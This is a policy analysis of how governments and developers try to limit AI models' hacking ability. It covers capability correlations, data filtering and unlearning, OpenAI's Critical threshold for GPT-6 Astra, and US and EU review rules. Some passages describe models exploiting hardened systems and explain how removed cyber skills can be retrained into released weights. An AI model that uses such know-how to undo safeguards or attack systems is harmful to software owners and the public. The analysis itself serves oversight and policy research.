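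In April 2024, Anthropic let staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, begin testing its Claude models by questioning them. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. After a year of testing, Anthropic and the agency began to develop safeguards together.

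The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic a list of warning signs to look for in conversations, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in testing. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says Anthropic tested it on more than 300 invented prompts and the NNSA confirmed whether its classifications were correct. On 300 prompts, 96% accuracy would mean about 12 mistakes.

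This arrangement lets a company act on knowledge it isn't allowed to have, but outsiders cannot check how well the model answered the agency's questions. Private trials don't fill this gap, and the nuclear scenario in Amazon's study was about smuggling material, not designing a device. Hacking tests rarely need secret knowledge, because a program can check whether the model broke into the system.

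### How narrowly each ability can be restricted

Almost every organisation that runs software needs someone to look for flaws in it, but far fewer people, including vaccine researchers, need help growing dangerous viruses. Software makers can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, though some customers are slow to install the update. A new vaccine takes months at best, and then somebody has to manufacture and distribute it. Giving defenders a strong hacking model can therefore make everyone safer fairly quickly, while spreading knowledge of how to make a pathogen has no such quick benefit.

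Harmless and harmful requests can be hard to tell apart in both fields, but the difficult cases differ. The subject of a hacking request may not reveal whether the system's owner has given permission. The subject of a biology request reveals more, since a question about a blood test is plainly different from one about making a virus spread. The difficult biology cases are in professional research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

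Fable 5 is one of the two Anthropic models that the US government restricted in June. At launch, Anthropic diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model, while people in other fields could still use Fable 5. In August the company narrowed this block, which cut the number of diverted questions by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but not those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it is still unsuitable for professional drug development. A block on everything related to hacking would disrupt far more legitimate work, because it would cover much of ordinary programming.

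Developers can restrict biological and chemical help by subject and make exceptions for vetted scientists, whose institutions can vouch for them. But biological tests don't reliably show where the danger begins, so a cautious developer will also block a good deal of harmless research. Restrictions on hacking have to depend much more on who is asking and whose system is involved. Nuclear weapons design is easier to restrict than hacking or biological and chemical help, since hardly anyone outside government needs it and states also control the material.

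Some biological abilities come in separate models, which makes them easier to isolate. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that models trained on genetic sequences had helped to design 16 working viruses that kill bacteria. A government could restrict such a model without affecting people who use chatbots for writing or programming, but biologists looking for new treatments would lose a useful tool.

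## Can cyber-offence be separated from general ability?

Unlike some biological abilities, hacking ability is usually found in large models that people also use to write and repair ordinary software. How far anyone can isolate it depends on how much of it comes from general ability rather than specific training. The ability to find flaws seems to improve with general ability, but developers may be able to hold back the ability to exploit them for a while.

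### What attackers and defenders have in common

Suppose two people ask a model to examine the software behind a town council's payment website. One works for the company that makes the software and the other for a criminal gang. For both, the model reads the code, guesses where it might mishandle unexpected input, tests the guess and works out how serious the fault is. The tasks differ only at the end, when the employee asks for a repair and the criminal asks for a way to break in.

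*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla's engineers used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which they fixed in Firefox 150. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of the same flaws and would have had no reason to report them.

Defenders sometimes need working exploits too. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested Mythos on its own live code, and the model combined several minor bugs and wrote code to check whether an attacker could exploit them. Security teams often have more suspected flaws than they can repair at once, and they can use working exploits to identify the most urgent ones. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would give Cloudflare more suspected flaws to sort through and less evidence about which to repair first.

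The overlap would explain why hacking ability has risen in models that nobody built for hacking. AISI regards it as a by-product of general advances in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* (2026). Anthropic deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks, but said in the announcement that Willison quotes that the model had still improved substantially at them by becoming more capable in general. The two OpenAI models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network are also general-purpose. Help Net Security reports that they drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems, all subjects a good systems programmer might study.

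This evidence is only suggestive. The developer of a "general-purpose" model may still have trained it on many security exercises. Even Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 covers only cyber tasks, and training on the public internet exposes a model to a great deal of text about security anyway. As of May 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a study isolating which changes in training caused the jump in hacking ability.

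### How closely the scores move together

If hacking were simply general ability applied to security, models' hacking scores would rise and fall with their other scores. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking allows a rough check because it includes seven models' scores on the same tests. The table gives CAISI's scores as percentages. CVE-Bench and Cybench measure hacking, SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes bugs in real software, and MMLU-Pro is an exam in academic subjects.

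| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 89.8 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 | 90.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 | 89.3 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 | 87.5 |

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exactly together). In these figures, coding scores have a correlation of 0.88 with scores on CVE-Bench and 0.74 with scores on Cybench, the two hacking tests. Models that were better at coding were generally better at hacking, but there were exceptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss beat DeepSeek V3.1 on both hacking tests despite scoring 12 points lower on coding. GPT-5 and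 Opus 4 were almost level on CVE-Bench, but GPT-5 led by 27 points on Cybench. Hacking ability is evidently not a single quantity, since the two hacking tests have a correlation of only 0.80 with each other, which is lower than the correlation between CVE-Bench and coding.

Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, particularly because three come from the same company. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.37 to 0.98.

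Even a precise figure would leave open why the scores move together. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have also had more lessons. In the same way, hacking and coding scores might rise together only because newer models are better at everything. Partial correlation is a check for this. It estimates how strong the link would be among models of equal general ability:

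partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between cyber and coding scores, r₁₃ between cyber and general scores, and r₂₃ between coding and general scores. Suppose these are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. The numerator is 0.90 − 0.855 = 0.045, the denominator is √(0.19 × 0.0975), or about 0.136, and the result is about 0.33. Most of the apparently strong link between cyber and coding scores came from general ability. Among models with equal general ability, knowing which was best at coding would give an official only a weak clue to which was best at cyber-offence.

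When all the correlations are high, small errors in them change the partial correlation a lot. If the correlation between cyber and coding were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.48, and if it were 0.85, the partial correlation would be slightly below zero. A handful of models is too few to measure a correlation that accurately.

Unlike the invented example, CAISI's scores suggest that hacking depends on coding in particular, but the evidence is weak. Controlling for general ability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, lowers the correlation between CVE-Bench and coding scores only from 0.88 to 0.82. However, all seven models scored between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro, so it hardly distinguishes them. A broad index of general ability and several dozen models would give a much better answer.

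A correlation between cyber-offence and general ability can't show whether the two are separable, because it reflects only the models that companies have chosen to build. If every developer trains on much the same mixture of code and security material, scores for both will rise together, even if a different mixture would have made them diverge. More useful evidence comes from models that are unusually strong or weak at cyber-offence for their general ability.

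### Good programmers that write poor exploits

Kimi K3 appeared to have strong general ability but to be weaker at cyber-offence. Fortune (2026) reports that it consistently ranked in the top three on the benchmarks that Moonshot published, but when AISI and CAISI tested it on writing exploits, it scored less than half the average of the leading American models.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, may explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a developer who copied Claude's answers would collect a lot of good code but very little exploit code.

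The theory would also fit GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. But it did even worse than Kimi K3 on the governments' exploit test. Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The scores are only weak evidence of copying, though, since other explanations fit them too.

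One possible explanation is that Kimi K3 was less capable in general than it looked, because Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish. Another is the usual lag between open and closed models. AISI had already estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, and Kimi K3's results were in line with that.

Exploit-writing may also take specialised practice, which Moonshot had not yet given the model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports this explanation. Irregular found that Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack across several systems and recover from repeated setbacks, which GLM-5.2 often failed to do. On Irregular's harder set of vulnerability-research challenges, Kimi K3 made meaningful progress but produced no verified solutions. This suggests that its general skills as an agent carried over to hacking but were not enough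 to complete the specialist work at the end.

Later events make lack of practice the most convincing explanation. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 that more than doubled its success rate on the company's own exploit test. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 within months of GLM-5.2. By August, GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company delayed publishing its weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Governments therefore get little protection from such a weakness, because a single new release can remove it.

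Opus 5 is a better test of separability because Anthropic deliberately held back the training. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes it as the leading model on the company's coding and knowledge-work evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says it matches Mythos 5, then the company's strongest hacking model, on many evaluations. Quartz reports that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of one set of tests, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but produced working exploits for only four challenges, compared with 13. If the two models were equally good at producing exploits, a split of the 17 successes at least this uneven would occur by chance at most about 5% of the time.

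The research group Epoch AI warns against conflating finding vulnerabilities with exploiting them. Opus 5, for example, became almost as good as the best model at finding them without any special training, but lagged well behind at exploiting them. Training data may not explain the whole gap. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which is built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so Opus 5 may be a smaller model. To separate the effects of size and training data, Anthropic would have to train a second Opus 5 with the cyber tasks included.

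An attacker can still use a model that finds flaws but does not write exploits. A competent criminal who learns where a flaw is may be able to write the exploit without help, and finding the flaw is often slower. Withholding help with exploits therefore does more to stop beginners than skilled attackers.

### Leaving the material out of training

Several companies have not only declined to add cyber training but also tried to remove cyber ability from their models. Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, when it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. Opus 4.7 scored 20 points below Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks. But Anthropic says Opus 4.7 was also less capable in general, and it gives no score for a version trained without the experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gap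 the experiment caused.

Opus 4.7 clearly kept its useful abilities. The Decoder reports that its accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents was 80.6%, up from 57.1% for the previous model, and Anthropic reported notable gains in software engineering. Further training might restore the missing skill, but that matters less than it would for an open-weight model, because Anthropic keeps the weights.

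Moonshot published the more informative result, a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the removal. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily during training. The company traced this rise to some security material in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, though rewarding it for security tasks comes fairly close to doing so.

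For the public version, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested both versions on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of Kimi K3 and a rival from DeepSeek.

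| Model | Tasks solved | Same score out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, public version | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages match a whole number of successes out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the model failed two before the removal and four after it. Two equally good versions would split six failures at least that unevenly about 66% of the time, so the removal might have had no effect. The test may have had 42 tasks or a larger multiple of 21, which would make the evidence stronger, but the drop of 9.5 points is much less certain than its decimal place suggests.

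Measuring success within three attempts could also hide a larger loss. If every task were equally hard, a 90.5% chance of success within three attempts would mean a 54% chance on each attempt, and 81% would mean 43%. The difference would matter little to an attacker who can retry for a few dollars.

The results from further training of Kimi K3 are more informative. When Moonshot left out the security material, the score still rose from 33% to 81%, five-sixths of the improvement it got with the material included. The removal may have missed some relevant data, and Kimi K3 had already learned from any security material in its original training. Even so, this is strong evidence that practice at general coding and long tasks can produce most of a model's exploit-writing skill. Leaving out the cyber training limited exploitation skill much less at Moonshot than it seemed to at Anthropic, which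 makes it harder to draw a general lesson from Opus 5.

Removing the material caused no obvious loss of useful ability in Moonshot's model. Constantin reports that the public version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, which put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and within a point of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 61.2% on a test of longer coding projects, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. These results show that the removal did not severely weaken the model, but finding out whether it lost any ability would require a comparison with the version that kept the material. Any loss would most likely appear in defensive security work, which general coding tests hardly measure.

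Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and anyone who has them can restore the lost ability by adding the training that was left out. The company has said which kinds of training raised the score, and publicly disclosed vulnerabilities can be used as training material. Since the model is already close to its untouched version, closing the gap would probably take little extra training.

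Tencent's Hy4, released on 4 November, is harder to judge. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista, reports that the company limited security training to defensive uses, such as identifying flaws and helping to fix them. The Straits Times, under the same headline, reports that Tencent filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing. Tencent's own specialists then found no sign that the model posed a higher risk of helping users to break into software, but they gave no before-and-after score, and the company had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Ding and Anderson point out that China had just proposed to ban the export of some hacking technology.

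Tencent tried to separate finding flaws from exploiting them, which is roughly where Opus 5's results suggest a separation might work. But two of the excluded subjects are everyday work for defenders. Analysts use reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code, to understand new malware, and many security firms employ penetration testers. If the filter worked as Tencent intended, the model is less useful to these people, though the company has not said by how much.

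Tencent said it would publish Hy4's weights later, along with a report on its safety testing. Outsiders could then measure both losses and try to train the excluded skills back in. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk.

### Removing knowledge and removing skill

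Researchers have tested removing abilities under more controlled conditions, mostly on subjects other than hacking. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make a trained model lose what it learned, which is called unlearning. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that adversaries can easily bypass most current methods because these intervene after the main training.

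The filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) support that preference. The researchers filtered knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to teach the model that knowledge with up to 10,000 further updates to its weights, using 305 million tokens. The filtered model resisted this training better than models protected by earlier methods. A previous study of a similar idea had used models less than a tenth of that size and stopped after 500 updates, too few to test what a determined group might do with downloaded weights.

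Filtering in this way did not noticeably harm the model's unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. This is a serious weakness in filtering as a safeguard against hacking, because an agent attacking a network usually has internet access and security researchers publish much of what they find.

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens from the training data, which reduced medical ability as much as discarding every document that mentioned medicine, but did less harm to other abilities. With the filter, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing to reach the same level of medical ability. If that factor held for a filtered model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, it would be about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered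 model trained with 10²². The filter also became more effective as the models grew.

A result from November 2026 seems to contradict this. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for single skills in models of chess, the board game Othello, molecules, bracket patterns and web text. One chess model was never explicitly trained to respond to check, an attack on the king. It still ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model with that training, because it had learned so much from the rest of the game.

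When the researchers then gave models the withheld data, the models learned the skill with a small fraction of the data that an untrained model needed. This fraction shrank as the models became better at everything else. They learned an equally difficult control rule much more slowly, so they were not simply quick to learn anything new. A model with 7 billion weights regained a withheld programming language in the same way.

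Both findings can be true, because Rathi and Radford measured how far a model falls behind while the data is missing, whereas Marosi and Antal measured how quickly the model catches up once somebody supplies it. The subject also matters, since a model cannot deduce the dose of a drug or the properties of a virus from unrelated text, but it can work out how to escape check in chess from the rules that govern every other move.

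Hacking requires both knowledge and skill. A filter might keep out knowledge, such as the details of a particular program's defences. But any good programming model needs the skill of understanding why code will misbehave, and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved at exploits largely through that kind of general practice. Filtering should therefore work less well for hacking than for biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) identifies the same conflict between safety and usefulness, since strong coding ability is very valuable commercially and also helps attackers. It adds that training datasets are so large that developers can hardly be sure of removing every harmful example.

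Researchers could now run a direct experiment on hacking by training the public version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on security exercises, a few at a time, and recording how much training it takes to raise its score from 81% to 90.5%. They would need more than 21 tasks to measure the change.

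## How much of an ability is too much, and who decides?

Developers cannot yet cleanly remove hacking ability from a good general model, so somebody has to decide how much of it is acceptable. A test score alone is not enough to decide this. If a model breaks into a simulated network in six of ten attempts, an official still has to choose what to compare that result with and what to do if it is borderline.

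### Absolute, relative and marginal thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of ability, such as breaking into a particular simulated network in at least half of all attempts. A model that reaches it counts as dangerous whatever other models can do. Such a threshold is easy to understand, but hacking ability has been doubling in months, so if one model reaches the threshold this spring, most new models may reach it by next spring. Officials must then either restrict all of them or raise the threshold even though the models have not become safer.

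A relative threshold covers models that are close to the best available. The EU's AI Act and China's proposed "global top ten" test both use one. New abilities usually appear first in the leading models, so a relative threshold works better as an early warning than as a limit on harm.

A marginal threshold is based on how much risk a model adds beyond the tools attackers can already use. Suppose a criminal gang makes 200 attacks a year and succeeds in 2% of them, or four. A new model would raise its success rate to 5%, or ten attacks, but a free model it could already download would raise the rate to 4.5%, or nine. The new model therefore adds only one successful attack a year, rather than the six it would add if the free model didn't exist.

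That comparison assumes the gang makes the same number of attacks with either model. If the new model is also fast enough for the gang to make 400 attacks, it adds 11 successes.

| What the gang can already use | Attacks with the new model | Successes without it | Successes with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 200 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Free model, 4.5% success | 200 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Free model, 4.5% success | 400 | 9 | 20 | 11 |

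*The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that when the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said that other models already offered the ability in question and that defenders used it routinely. This argument is about what Fable 5 added to existing models, so its strength depends on whether attackers could have got the same help from those models with their safeguards on.

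Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose a government restricts only models that add more than one success per 200 attacks, and developers release ten models in turn, each adding exactly one. The gang's successes rise from nine to 19 without the government restricting any of the models.

A fixed baseline prevents this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, staff closely track a type of harm only if nobody could have caused it in the same way with older tools, such as those available in 2021. Against such a baseline, the gang's new model adds six successes, however many free models have come out since. But a company using a fixed baseline may withhold help that anyone can get elsewhere, which hinders its customers more than it hinders attackers.

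OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, conclude that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because it lets the least careful developer set the standard that OpenAI has to beat.

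### Borderline results

Whatever the threshold, officials need a rule for test results that don't show which side of it a model is on. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and testers make ten attempts. By the Wilson formula, a model that succeeds at most once is clearly below the threshold, and one that succeeds nine or ten times is clearly above it. With two to eight successes, the model could be on either side.

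If a model is tested ten times against a threshold of a 50% success rate, any result from two to eight successes leaves doubt about whether it is above the threshold. An official who restricts every model that might be above it will restrict a model that succeeds twice, while an official who waits for proof will clear a model that succeeds eight times. A hundred attempts would narrow the doubtful range to between 41 and 59 successes, but would not show whether the test resembles a real attack.

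### OpenAI's thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. They concern severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
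| Critical | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | The same, plus safeguards against severe harm during development |

Both thresholds are meant to be absolute, but applying them takes a lot of judgement. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

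OpenAI gave the first warning about Astra on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in the unreleased model. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

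The evidence was still "preliminary" on 18 August, when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

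OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence for the change. Memorisation may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published flaw.

The more persuasive tests involved a widely used browser and an operating system, both of which OpenAI considered hardened. Its experts gave Astra the source code, some standard tools and a goal. They supervised the model for safety but offered no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break through the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the public release's defences, and another 12 hours to succeed against the public release itself. On the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

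The Critical rating is debatable. Irregular's separate tests of Astra produced no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems. But OpenAI bases its ratings on all the evidence rather than one score, and Astra later succeeded on AISI's hardest simulated network, which suggests the company's caution was justified.

OpenAI still released Astra after it crossed the threshold, but on different terms. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August the company paused only part of the work, and by September it had judged its new safeguards sufficient. It may well have been right, but it had also set the threshold and run most of the tests.

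### The unpublished American threshold

The US government makes its equivalent decision in secret. The NSA director designates covered frontier models after consulting other officials, including those at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) (Defense One, 2026). Developers may refuse to give the government early access, but they can't refuse the designation. They also can't opt out of the NSA's assessments, and the agency might not tell them the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA would presumably need a developer's help to test an unreleased model, so if the developer refused early access, the agency might designate the model only after release.

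On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the framework for these reviews was complete, and staff discussed it with AI companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish it and will give the details only to companies that take part. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that met officials, but the White House announced no agreements.

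The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the model's release, which partly answers the last question.

Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the government would vet only top-tier models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, officials are using a relative threshold to choose models for the classified test of hacking ability. That would exclude Chinese open-weight models and perhaps a small specialist such as Rowan, the invented model that is excellent at hacking but weak at nearly everything else.

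Earlier drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a covered model instead of 30. A&O Shearman sees the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. De Mooy objects that the government has not defined when the 30 days begin, what happens when they end or what would justify an extension.

There is little public evidence of how officials have used the framework since August. Astra would be an obvious candidate for designation. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies to test the model, and it released Astra 27 days later, which would fit within a 30-day review. But the company attributed the delay to its own work on safeguards and did not mention a designation in its announcements from those weeks.

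### Arguments about secrecy

Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy, arguing that there is not much to hide because nobody yet has a settled way to certify a model as safe. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government advance knowledge of what is coming, which could help it with both attack and defence and which it would want to keep private anyway.

A better argument for keeping a test secret is that developers could train a model to get round it if it were published. The NSA might also want to test models on software flaws that nobody has reported to the software's makers, and publishing that test would reveal the flaws to attackers.

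This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the whole process. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should remain classified, but she wants officials to disclose what kinds of ability lead to a review, and to publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. OpenAI showed with Astra that partial disclosure is possible when it published its threshold in words but withheld the names of the products the model had broken into.

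Critics complain mainly about unpredictability, which probably hurts small companies most, because companies that take part get the details. However, publishing a threshold for hacking ability would help less than critics suggest. OpenAI wrote its own threshold and had full access to its model Astra, yet after several days of testing it still could not say whether Astra was above or below the threshold.

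The lack of an appeal is harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. De Mooy wants developers to receive a written explanation and to be able to appeal to a different authority.

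Some critics say that the voluntary scheme works as a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made this argument in June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, came to the same conclusion after the framework was finished. It argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that companies have good reason to agree to official requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown.

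Both events are good evidence of pressure, but they happened before officials had finished the framework, so they do not show how it works in practice. A licensing law would normally set out conditions, deadlines and a route of appeal. If the critics are right, developers have the burdens of licensing without those protections.

Secrecy also affects who gets a restricted model. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access in August and found no published criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use this discretion to favour one party or company over another. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would let a small water company, for example, check whether it qualifies.

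### A public screen and a classified test

De Mooy's compromise, a public screen followed by classified tests, could work for the two invented models from earlier. Suppose a developer must notify the government if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or if the model writes working exploits for at least 30 of 100 published test vulnerabilities. Cedar, the large general model, meets the first condition, and Rowan meets the second. The classified tests then clear Cedar, because it is poor at hacking, and flag Rowan.

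Both developers would know in advance that there would be a review, but not its outcome. However, officials would have to test many harmless models like Cedar. A dishonest developer could also train a model to score just below 30 on the public test, so the government would need to check some models that scored below that threshold.

De Mooy would also limit what can happen after the test. Officials would have to choose from a short list of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a delay of fixed length, and give written reasons. If they missed the deadline, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. This would encourage quick reviews, but it would be risky for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it if a late result shows that it is dangerous.

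The Atlantic Council proposes similar rules for emergencies. The government would have to find broad and continuing harm before suspending a model already in public use, and send that finding to committees of Congress within 48 hours. A suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. The Council also wants a published distinction between a flaw the developer can repair and a national security emergency.

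### CAISI or the NSA

Some critics would rather the NSA did not lead. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), finds it notable that an intelligence agency makes the final decision instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to lead the testing, because a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding.

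CAISI has the experience for this role. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*), and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. But it has a small budget and no permanent leader. The NSA knows far more than CAISI does about how foreign governments attack networks. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has an interest in strong hacking models beyond public safety.

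Developers might also become less willing to cooperate with CAISI if its findings could lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council recognises this problem and suggests that the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. This would be hard to achieve for unreleased models, because the companies hold nearly all the information about them.

Officials appear to have reduced CAISI's public role soon after the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. CAISI still published its assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI on 23 July, so the pause was either incomplete or short.

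Kimi K3 may have been an exception because it was a Chinese model that was already public, not one that an American company had shared in confidence. AP reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which suggests the instruction still had some effect. Meanwhile, the public learned from Britain's AISI how OpenAI's Astra models performed on the hardest government hacking test.

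### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has stronger formal powers, and it must use them more openly. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can test the model if those documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying. It may also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can use outside experts for these tests and require access to the model, including its source code.

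| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | NSA director | European Commission |
| What brings a model in | Classified test of hacking ability | Capabilities equal to the most advanced models', presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| When officials test it | Before wider release, if the developer agrees | Mainly after release, on a formal request with reasons and a deadline |
| If the developer refuses access | No penalty in the order | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
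| What can follow | A period of access for the government, then for trusted partners | Demands to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Public record | No published list of covered models | The Act requires a published list of models with systemic risk |
| How to challenge a decision | No published procedure | A hearing before any fine, then the EU courts |

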